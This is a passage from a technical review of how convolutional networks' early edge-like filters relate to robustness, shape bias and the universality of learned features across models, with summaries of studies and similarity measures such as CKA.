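Oyallon and colleagues also checked what their fixed layers discard. They started from noise and adjusted it until its wavelet output matched that of a real picture. With windows of up to 16 pixels, this produced a good copy of the picture. With windows of 32 or 64 pixels, the outputs matched almost perfectly, but some corners and borders were missing from the copy. Very different pictures can therefore have nearly the same output, which would make them hard for a later layer to separate. At 128 pixels, little survived except some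 textures. They used smaller windows for classification, so their success shows that early layers can be generic but doesn't show that any early layer would work.

Two equally accurate networks may still rely on different cues. Malhotra and colleagues' fixed Gabor filters lowered accuracy but made a single-pixel shortcut much harder to use. Oyallon and colleagues did not run a comparable test of which cues their learned categories depend on.

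### Random filters

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze every filter wider than one pixel at its random starting values, in all layers, and trained everything else. On ImageNet, this lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 35 percentage points, but several other networks lost only 3 to 8.

The networks that lost little have 1-by-1 convolutions after their wider filters. These convolutions mix the maps from the layer before, and mixing the outputs of two filters is the same as applying one mixed filter:

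a₁(w₁ ⋆ x) + a₂(w₂ ⋆ x) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂) ⋆ x

Here w₁ and w₂ are the frozen filters and a₁ and a₂ are learned weights. A 3-by-3 filter for one input map has nine weights, so nine random filters are almost always enough to build any such filter exactly, including an edge detector. In ordinary networks, other operations come between the two layers, so the equation holds only roughly.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested this explanation by placing a 1-by-1 convolution directly after every wider filter in a ResNet-18 variant. Accuracy with frozen random filters rose from 37.9 to 61.3 per cent. With 64 times as many random filters to mix, it reached 72.5 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the ordinary network.

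These results don't show that a network can do without edge detectors. The filters were random, but the network learned how to combine them, and with more filters to combine, the mixed filters in the first layer became less random and more like ordinary learned ones. The network that scored 37.9 per cent had little opportunity to mix filters, and its score was still far above chance. But its later filters were random too, so the loss of accuracy can't be attributed to the early layers.

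### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, built VOneNet by replacing the first block of ResNet-50 with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1). Its Gabor filters vary in orientation, size and stripe width as widely as neurons recorded in primates do. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to light and dark in particular places, and the other half imitate complex cells, which respond to an edge whichever side is darker. The model adds random noise with variance equal to each unit's activation, because the responses of real neurons vary in a similar way. The rest of the network learns from ImageNet as usual.

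The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. "Attacked" pictures are adversarial examples calculated from the network's weights, and "corrupted" pictures have ordinary damage such as blur, random noise or fog. The scores for the two reduced versions are the full version's scores adjusted by the differences that Dapello and colleagues report.

| Network | Ordinary | Attacked | Corrupted |
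|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |
| VOneNet without fine Gabor filters | 67.0 | 47.3 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained on attacked pictures | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |

Removing the fine Gabor filters illustrates the data-processing inequality. The later layers could no longer use much of the fine detail, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 4.7 points. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose slightly because blur and random noise mostly affect fine detail.

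Most of the protection against attacks depended on the noise. Without it, the front end improved on ResNet-50 by only about 4 points. But adding the same kind of noise to ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's overall gain on attacked and corrupted pictures, so the noise and the V1-like features work better together.

The noise also changed what the later layers learned. When the researchers trained with noise but switched it off during the attack and the test, more than half of the protection remained. The Gabor filters were fixed throughout, so the remaining protection must have come from the layers above them.

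A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2020 conference doubted that the attacks were strong enough. An attacker has to estimate which changes will do the most harm, and noise makes the estimate unreliable. Dapello and colleagues averaged ten estimates at each step, which the reviewer thought might be too few. The test with the noise switched off partly addresses this concern, because noise could not distort the attacker's estimates.

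It is less clear whether resemblance to V1 protects the network. Across 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of V1 neurons also withstood weak attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85. But VOneNet predicts those responses about equally well with and without noise, and only the noisy version is much harder to fool. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) argues that wavelets offer better protection than the V1 model. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) instead makes the imitation more complete by adding the stages of vision before the cortex.

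Making the first layer more brain-like does not make the whole network more brain-like either. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measured, at each layer, how sharply a network's activity changes direction as its input follows a smooth sequence of images. In a network with the VOneNet front end, the path of this activity became straighter through the V1 stages, then much more curved at the stage that adds noise. The later convolutional layers did not straighten it again, although in several other biologically inspired models the path became straighter with depth.

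Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, put the same front end on AlexNet and tested the network's use of shape with blurred pictures, pictures with scrambled or covered tiles, and cue-conflict images. The results were very similar to those of AlexNet with its ordinary first layer. The front end gives later layers a wide range of coarse and fine filters, but it doesn't make them rely mainly on overall shape.

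### Training on blurred pictures

Blurring the training pictures is a less direct way to alter early layers. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of stripes with wavelength λ by

exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

Blurring a picture with σ = 4 pixels leaves less than 1 per cent of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, but 73 per cent in stripes that repeat every 32 pixels. A network that must recognise both sharp and blurred pictures therefore can't depend only on fine detail. Work by Subramanian and colleagues (2023) gives this idea some support. According to *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), they found that people and networks use different ranges of coarse and fine detail, and that this difference explains both texture bias and vulnerability to attacks.

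Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight kinds of convolutional network on greyscale ImageNet pictures. In the strong-blur condition, they used blur levels of σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels equally often, so a fifth of the pictures were sharp. In the weak-blur condition, which was based on measurements of the out-of-focus blur people see in daily life, 69 per cent were sharp.

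Strong blur made units respond best to wider stripes. On cue-conflict images, the strong-blur networks chose the shape over the texture more than 60 per cent of the time, while weak blur caused only a small shift from the usual preference for texture. The strong-blur networks also coped better with most kinds of image damage, including random noise they had never seen in training, but not with fog, snow or low contrast. Under one kind of attack, accuracy rose from 13.6 to 19.6 per cent. This gain was much smaller than VOneNet's, though VOneNet was tested with different attacks.

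Yoshihara and colleagues found a smaller effect of blur on the use of shape than Jang and Tong did. They trained AlexNet on 16 categories and blurred half of the pictures with σ = 4. The network then recognised blurred pictures about as well as people did, but its preference for shape increased only slightly. It was also no better at recognising pictures with alternate tiles greyed out, which keep the overall shape. Jang and Tong blurred more of their pictures, and some of them more heavily. This is the most likely reason for the difference, since Jang and Tong's networks trained with weak blur changed only a little.

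Blur may also matter less than contrast sensitivity. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that imitate how children's visual sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision develop. Imitating sharpness alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, and adding colour raised it to 0.44. Contrast sensitivity had a much larger effect. Coarse images mostly show textures at low contrast and the overall structure of objects at high contrast.

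All these networks learned every layer from the altered pictures, so a change in their behaviour could come from any layer. Yoshihara and colleagues provide a better test by comparing the activations for sharp and blurred copies of the same picture. In AlexNet's first layer, the correlation between these activations was 0.76 after training on sharp pictures and 0.84 after training on both sharp and blurred ones. The first layer had shifted towards coarser patterns, which makes its responses to the two copies more similar.

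With the V1 front end, training could not change the first layer, so the correlation in that layer was the same after either kind of training. In the layers above, the correlation was higher after training on both sharp and blurred pictures. The network had kept the same early filters and learned to tolerate blur by relying on what the sharp and blurred copies have in common. Coarser first-layer filters help a network tolerate blur but are not necessary.

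They also trained AlexNet on sharp and blurred pictures of 15 categories, but only on sharp pictures of a sixteenth. The network later recognised 19 per cent of blurred pictures from the sixteenth category, compared with 78 per cent from the others. Yet in the middle layers, its responses to sharp and blurred copies of a picture were almost as similar for the sixteenth category as for the others. Features that tolerated blur were apparently available, but the later layers did not make full use of them. The network may have learned to treat blur as evidence against the sixteenth category, because none of that category's training pictures were blurred.

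### Changing the cue without changing the first layer

A network's reliance on shape can change while its first layer stays much the same. *The Shape of Events* studied this with event cameras, which record only changes in brightness at each pixel and so capture contours better than colour or flat surfaces. The researchers trained new networks on ordinary colour pictures from ImageNet to reproduce the class probabilities of a network trained on event recordings of those pictures.

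One new network learned only from those probabilities. Its first-layer filters became smoother and more alike across the three colours, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 53.5 per cent, compared with 73.9 per cent for a standard network. A second network learned from both the probabilities and the usual labels, and its accuracy was 69.7 per cent. Its first-layer filters measured close to the standard network's in smoothness and similarity across colours, although some individual filters looked smoother.

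Both networks classified cue-conflict images by shape much more often than the standard network did. The one that also used labels depended less on colour too. Its score fell by 5.1 points when the test pictures were converted to greyscale, compared with 11.5 for the standard network. Those overall measures of the first-layer filters would not have revealed either change.

*On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) followed a ResNet-18 through a long training run in which its error on test images fell, rose and fell again. The first-layer filters looked almost the same at epochs 13, 42 and 1,000. Of the four later layers examined, only the 17th showed a clear change in its balance of shape and texture. The study did not fix or alter the early layers, but it also found the change late in the network.

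Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, kept all the convolutional filters of a trained network but altered the max-pooling steps, which keep the largest number in each small block of a map. They spaced out the positions that each step compares, so that it covered a wider area, and retrained only the final layer. Accuracy improved on image collections in which shape matters most, such as illustrations and sketches. A network can therefore use shape differently with the same filters if it combines their outputs over larger distances.

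### Drawings and sketches

Line drawings are a demanding test of features learned from photographs, because they contain edges but almost no colour or surface texture. In *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) showed VGG-16 the same 42 objects as photographs, accurate line drawings and simplified sketches. People recognised all three well. The network, trained on ImageNet, did well on photographs but poorly on drawings and sketches.

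In its middle layers, however, two objects that produced similar activations as photographs tended to do so as drawings too. This agreement dropped sharply after the fourth pooling layer. In a VGG-16 trained on stylised images to rely less on texture, the agreement was much higher in the late layers but no different in the earlier ones. This training also improved recognition of drawings, but not of sketches.

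The researchers then froze the original network up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the rest on about 50 drawings for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Afterwards it recognised the drawings about as well as the photographs. The features learned from photographs were therefore already sufficient, and the original network had failed on drawings because of how its last layers used them. However, the frozen part includes ten of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, so the experiment shows only that the early and middle features together are sufficient, and doesn't isolate the contribution of the edge detectors.

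The retrained network still recognized the simplified sketches poorly. The frozen layers may have discarded information that sketches require, such as how distant parts of an outline relate. The drawings used for retraining may also have been too realistic to teach the later layers how people simplify objects. Retraining only the later layers on abstract sketches would help to decide between these explanations. If that worked, the frozen features would be enough for sketches too. If it failed but retraining the whole network on the same sketches worked, the frozen layers would probably be the obstacle.

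## Do networks that agree on edges also agree on high-level features?

Nearly all networks trained on photographs learn edge detectors, and some researchers treat this as the first sign that networks share many other features. If networks with different designs and training all learn to detect the same edges, they may also learn the same features for fur, wheels and dogs, and perhaps these match the categories people use. That would make any given network more likely to have human-like categories, but finding edge detectors in it would barely change that probability, since nearly all networks have them.

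### The universality claim

Universality is the idea that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues proposed it in *Zoom In* as one of three claims they described as speculative. Two networks have analogous features if, for example, both contain curve detectors. They have analogous circuits if they also build those detectors from similar detectors for lines and smaller curves, with similar weights.

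The researchers acknowledged that their evidence, which came from early layers, was anecdotal. A couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, seemed to form in several architectures, including AlexNet and residual networks, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The dog-head and car circuits came from InceptionV1 alone.

Olah later made the claim more confidently in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He compared networks to animals with similar anatomies and said that the same features and circuits form even when the datasets and architectures differ. He finds the shared circuits more remarkable than the shared features. Shared circuits are also better evidence for the claim, because two units can respond to the same pictures for different reasons, while matching weights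 across several layers are hard to explain by chance.

### Natural abstractions

Universality is also part of a debate about intelligent systems in general. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of minds and machines would come to use them. An abstraction here is a compact summary that keeps the information needed for prediction and discards the rest. For instance, the angle of a gear is enough to predict how it will turn its neighbours, whatever its individual atoms are doing. If "dog" is a natural abstraction, a network trained on enough photographs of dogs should form roughly the human category.

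In a comment on the hypothesis, Olah noted that interpretability researchers discuss closely related ideas under the names "universality" and "convergent learning". He gave the circuit in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* as an example of one that recurs. In *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, Jan points to neurons that respond only to stimuli of a particular orientation, which biologists have found in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. Both examples are low-level features, and agreement on those may be much easier to reach than agreement on high-level features such as dogs.

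Sceptics argue that useful abstractions depend on a system's goals as well as its surroundings. Suppose two programs can each see and recolour a board of 36 black and white squares. One earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half, so it has a use for the category "top half". The other earns points for a white border and a black centre, so it needs "border" instead. Both must be able to tell whether a single square is black, so they could agree on the simplest feature and still form different categories. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that a more capable program with many different goals would eventually need both categories.

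*An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* also objects that current AI systems learn about a human-scale world through human instruments and theories, so any agreement between them may come from this common source. This applies well to image networks, which learn from photographs people chose to take and often from labels people assigned.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the weaker claim that different systems may arrive at the same abstraction when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins look alike for a similar reason, since they adapted to similar conditions despite having very different ancestors. A change in architecture or training could end the agreement. Image networks are a good place to test this because researchers can vary the training and measure agreement layer by layer.

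### Centred kernel alignment

Matching units seldom occupy the same position in two networks, and the networks may not have the same number of units. Researchers therefore usually compare which pictures each network represents as similar. A 2025 survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describes centred kernel alignment (CKA) as one of the most widely used measures of this kind.

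To calculate it, a researcher shows both networks the same pictures, records the activations in one layer of each, and subtracts each unit's average. If X_iu is the resulting activation of unit u for picture i, the similarity between pictures i and j is

K_ij = Σ_u X_iu × X_ju

With L_ij as the same quantity for the other network,

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where each sum covers all pairs of pictures. The score is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Reordering the units or multiplying all the activations by the same number makes no difference.

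For example, suppose three networks process four pictures: a bright dog, a dark dog, a bright airport and a dark airport. Network A has one unit, which outputs 1 for dogs and −1 for airports. Network B has one unit, which outputs 1 for bright pictures and −1 for dark ones. The CKA between A and B is 0. Network C has both kinds of unit, and its CKA with A is 0.71.

Suppose network C has nine copies of its brightness unit. The copies add no information, but C's CKA with A falls to 0.11. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call CKA's sensitivity to duplicated and rescaled units a weakness, because two networks can use the same features and still get a low score.

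### Older comparisons of early and late layers

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA, a way to compare networks. They used it to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The early layers matched well and the later layers less so. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the early match depended on training.

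This agrees with the transfer experiments of Yosinski and colleagues, and it is evidence against assuming that networks that agree on edges also agree on categories. The two groups of networks had learned similar early features from similar pictures, but their representations diverged in layers closer to the output, where the groups had different sets of classes.

The survey by Lu and colleagues also covers a study by Grigg and colleagues (2021), which found that networks trained with and without labels were strikingly similar in their intermediate layers but different in their final ones. Labels led the final layers to emphasise classes, while training without labels led them to ignore alterations to the image. By contrast, another study in the survey, by Raghu and colleagues (2021), found that convolutional networks and transformers diverged in early layers and converged in later ones.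 Networks can therefore agree more in late layers than in early ones, so agreement in late layers has to be measured separately.

Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that networks that generalised well to new pictures resembled one another more than overfitted networks did. The random-label experiments suggest that even networks that only memorised their labels can have similar first layers.

### How similarity scores can mislead

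Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks become more alike as they grow, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) challenged part of the evidence for this. They found that a network's width and depth can inflate similarity scores, and that the similarity between networks is mainly local, meaning that they agree on which pictures are a given picture's nearest neighbours.

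The effect of width is easy to see in CKA. Imagine two layers of p units each, filled with independent random numbers, and compared on n pictures. Their average CKA is roughly

p / (p + n)

With 9,000 units and 1,000 pictures, CKA gives unrelated layers a score of 0.9 because its sums include the similarity of each picture to itself. In a wide layer, this self-similarity is much larger than the random similarities between different pictures, so both sets of similarities have the same obvious pattern. An unbiased version of CKA removes this effect, and using more pictures reduces it.

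Two wide layers can score high on CKA with nothing in common, and two layers that use the same features in different amounts can score low. CKA also doesn't show which features two layers share. A score of 0.6 between two late layers could come from shared categories, shared colours, or both.

### Shared dimensions and the brain

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared individual dimensions, which are separate patterns of variation in a network's responses to pictures. They measured how consistently each of hundreds of thousands of dimensions appeared across networks with different architectures and training tasks. They also compared the dimensions with people's brain activity.

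Chen and Bonner found that networks that looked very different overall shared a common set of dimensions, and that these dimensions matched the brain best. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. Some of the shared dimensions in later layers seemed to represent high-level properties.

This is direct evidence that networks agree on more than edges, but similarity to brain scans is a limited test of what a network needs. Ten dimensions may be enough to reproduce the broad layout of brain responses but too few to distinguish a hundred breeds of dog.

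### What 162 networks have in common

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Roth and colleagues, including Bonner, investigated what the shared dimensions contain. They showed 162 networks the same 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. Ninety-nine of the networks were convolutional and 51 were transformers, and their training tasks and datasets varied widely.

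For each network, they took the activations in the penultimate layer, just before the output, and calculated the similarity of every pair of pictures:

S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / (2σ²))

Here z_i is the list of activations for picture i, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical activations give a similarity of 1, and very different ones give a similarity near 0. The researchers then looked for 50 dimensions that could reproduce these similarities:

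S_ij ≈ Σ_k W_ik × W_jk

W_ik is the weight of picture i on dimension k, and it can't be negative. If two pictures of meals have weights of 0.9 and 0.8 on a food dimension, that dimension adds 0.72 to their similarity. Because no dimension can cancel another, each tends to correspond to a group of pictures that have something in common.

All the networks saw the same pictures, so a dimension from one network can be compared with a dimension from another by comparing their weights. For dimensions w and v, the match is

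s = (Σ_i w_i v_i)² / (Σ_i w_i² × Σ_i v_i²)

An algorithm paired the 50 dimensions of one network with the 50 of another to maximize the total match score. To allow for chance, the researchers shuffled the pictures 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as the chance level, a. They then replaced each raw match score, s, with (s − a)/(1 − a), or with zero if that was negative. A raw score of 0.46 with a chance level of 0.10 would become 0.40. A dimension's universality is the average of its adjusted scores over the other 161 networks.

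The correction for chance addresses much of the concern about inflated scores. Universality also had almost no correlation (0.08) with the number of weights in a network.

Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, with an average of about 0.20. The top score is modest, but 1 was not a realistic maximum. When the researchers repeated the factorisation of a single network from different random starting points, the dimensions matched with a median score of only 0.84. The most widely shared dimension's score was 64 per cent of that median.

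### What the shared dimensions contain

Mahner and colleagues selected 1,059 representative dimensions and showed people the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each. In all, 432 people judged whether the pictures shared an object or concept ("semantic"), an appearance ("visual"), both, or neither.

Raters found no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 per cent were semantic or both semantic and visual. The proportion of purely visual dimensions was about the same at every level of universality.

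The labels are somewhat unreliable. When the researchers split each dimension's raters into two halves, the halves typically chose the same majority label only 57 per cent of the time. Dimensions labelled "both" were the least consistent, and the 80 per cent figure includes them.

A measure that doesn't depend on raters supports the same conclusion. For each dimension, the researchers calculated

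η² = variation between categories / total variation

η² is the share of the variation in a dimension's weights that is between categories. It is high if the dimension gives similar weights to all 12 pictures of a teapot and different weights to pictures of other things, and lower if the dimension separates shiny teapots from matt ones. The correlation between η² and universality was 0.63. About 78 per cent of the variation was between categories in the most universal tenth of dimensions, compared with about 29 per cent in the least universal tenth.

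However, the shared dimensions were no more important to a network's overall arrangement of pictures than the dimensions peculiar to that network, most of which people couldn't interpret. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the similarities. This loss had almost no correlation with universality (0.01). A list of shared concepts would therefore leave out much of how any particular network represents objects, although the test did not measure how much each dimension affects the class scores.

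### The same analysis at earlier layers

The penultimate layer of a classifier has to separate categories, so the choice of layer might explain why the shared dimensions were semantic. To check, Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the way through each network and collected new labels. In the table, the column for meaning gives the correlation between universality and the share of raters who chose "semantic" or "both". The last column gives the correlation between universality and the share of raters who found any common property.

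| Position in the network | Average universality | Correlation with meaning | Correlation with any common property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.377 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 50 per cent | 0.349 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 90 per cent | 0.243 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Average universality fell with depth, as the older comparisons would suggest. The researchers caution that each row measures agreement with a different set of dimensions, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

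Towards the output, the networks had less in common, but what they shared was more closely tied to the kinds of object in the pictures. At the earliest position, raters labelled only 3 per cent of the dimensions semantic and 14 per cent both semantic and visual. Purely semantic labels were no more common among the shared dimensions there than among the others, so the weak correlation came from the mixed dimensions. A dimension for green, leafy pictures could be mixed, since it would group plants by their colour and texture.

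### Networks that diverge after the early layers

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) studied how large networks arrive at their final representations. The transformer ViT and the convolutional network ConvNeXt had learned to classify ImageNet pictures. DINOv2 had learned without labels, and iGPT had learned to predict the next pixel of an image.

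They did not use CKA, because they wanted a measure based on near neighbours that could also show whether one layer contained more information than another. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each picture's nearest neighbour in layer A and finds its rank r among that picture's neighbours in layer B:

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average of r

N is the number of pictures. With 10,000 pictures and an average rank of 1,000, the imbalance is 0.2. It is close to 0 if the layers agree on nearest neighbours and about 1 if the nearest neighbours in A have random ranks in B. The imbalance from B to A can be different, since near neighbours in A may also be near in B without the reverse being true.

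Layers at similar relative depths usually matched best, with iGPT as the main exception. To find out what the layers had in common, Mahaut and Baroni grouped pictures by three low-level features: edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48 per cent of a picture's ten nearest neighbours shared one of its low-level groups, compared with about 15 per cent by chance.

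The networks then diverged. The influence of low-level features fell sharply by the late layers in the two classifiers but remained strong in DINOv2 and iGPT. In iGPT, it even rose slightly, to 51 per cent in the middle layers.

The researchers also compared the names that people had given to neighbouring pictures. In the classifiers and DINOv2, neighbours shared more names in later layers, so DINOv2 ended up organising pictures by both meaning and appearance. In iGPT, neighbours shared few names at any depth, with the most in the middle layers. This test used only 50 pictures and their neighbours, but the iGPT result fits its training task of predicting the next pixel, because that pixel's colour depends heavily on nearby colours and textures.

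The late layers of DINOv2 also predicted neighbours in other networks better than those networks predicted neighbours in DINOv2. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that this may be partly because DINOv2 retains low-level information. Two networks can therefore agree on categories while one keeps much more information about edges and colours.

iGPT is the clearest counterexample to the idea that networks that share edge detectors also share high-level concepts. Its early layers organised pictures by low-level features, as the other networks' early layers did, but its late layers did not organise them into categories that people name.

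### From late layers back to early ones

A theoretical result suggests that agreement may spread more readily from late layers to early ones. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish weak alignment, where weighted sums of one network's units can reproduce the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match one to one, apart from their scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned in two neighbouring layers, then

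share of matching units ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the earlier of the two layers, and m is the smallest number that the task requires that layer to use. If a task needs at least 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80 per cent of them must match. A harder task forces more units to match.

Another theorem assumes agreement only at the last layer. If neither network has redundant units, then for all but a vanishingly small set of possible weights, the agreement extends back through the earlier layers one at a time. Intuitively, a difference in an early layer would pass through the later ones and change the output.

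Real networks satisfy these conditions only roughly. Many have redundant units, and the outputs of two networks never agree exactly. The guarantee for imperfect agreement also weakens quickly with distance from the output. If an error can double at each layer going back, the error term in the guarantee grows by a factor of four per layer, or 1,024 over five layers.

Even where the theorem holds, it does not allow the reverse inference, because later weights can turn the same early features into different categories.

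### Independent evidence or an extrapolation from edges?

When Olah and colleagues proposed universality in 2020, the case for shared high-level features was largely extrapolated from early layers. Researchers have since measured late layers directly, and several controls suggest that the agreement between networks in those layers is not a by-product of shared image statistics.

Mahner and colleagues applied their method to the principal components of the raw pixels, which help explain why first-layer filters are so similar. The resulting dimensions had an average universality of 0.031 when scored against the trained networks, about the same as random noise (0.030). They also tested how well simple image statistics, such as brightness, edges and colour, could predict each dimension. The accuracy of these predictions had no correlation with the dimension's universality, whereas the accuracy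 of predictions based on the meanings of the category names had a correlation of 0.62.

Shared labels don't fully explain the agreement either. In a small comparison of nine transformers trained on the same pictures, those trained without captions were at least as universal as those trained to match pictures with captions.

The training task still matters, as the weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. The researchers compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and a network trained to remove noise from images had the least universal, though all 25 scored fairly low. In a separate group of four networks, the one trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects.

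There is therefore evidence, separate from their agreement on edges, that networks partly agree on high-level features, at least when they are trained on varied photographs for tasks that people find useful. An observer can't infer this agreement from the early layers of a particular network.

Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Mahner and colleagues used each network's dimensions to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42 per cent of the choices, compared with 37 per cent for the other half and 33 per cent by chance.
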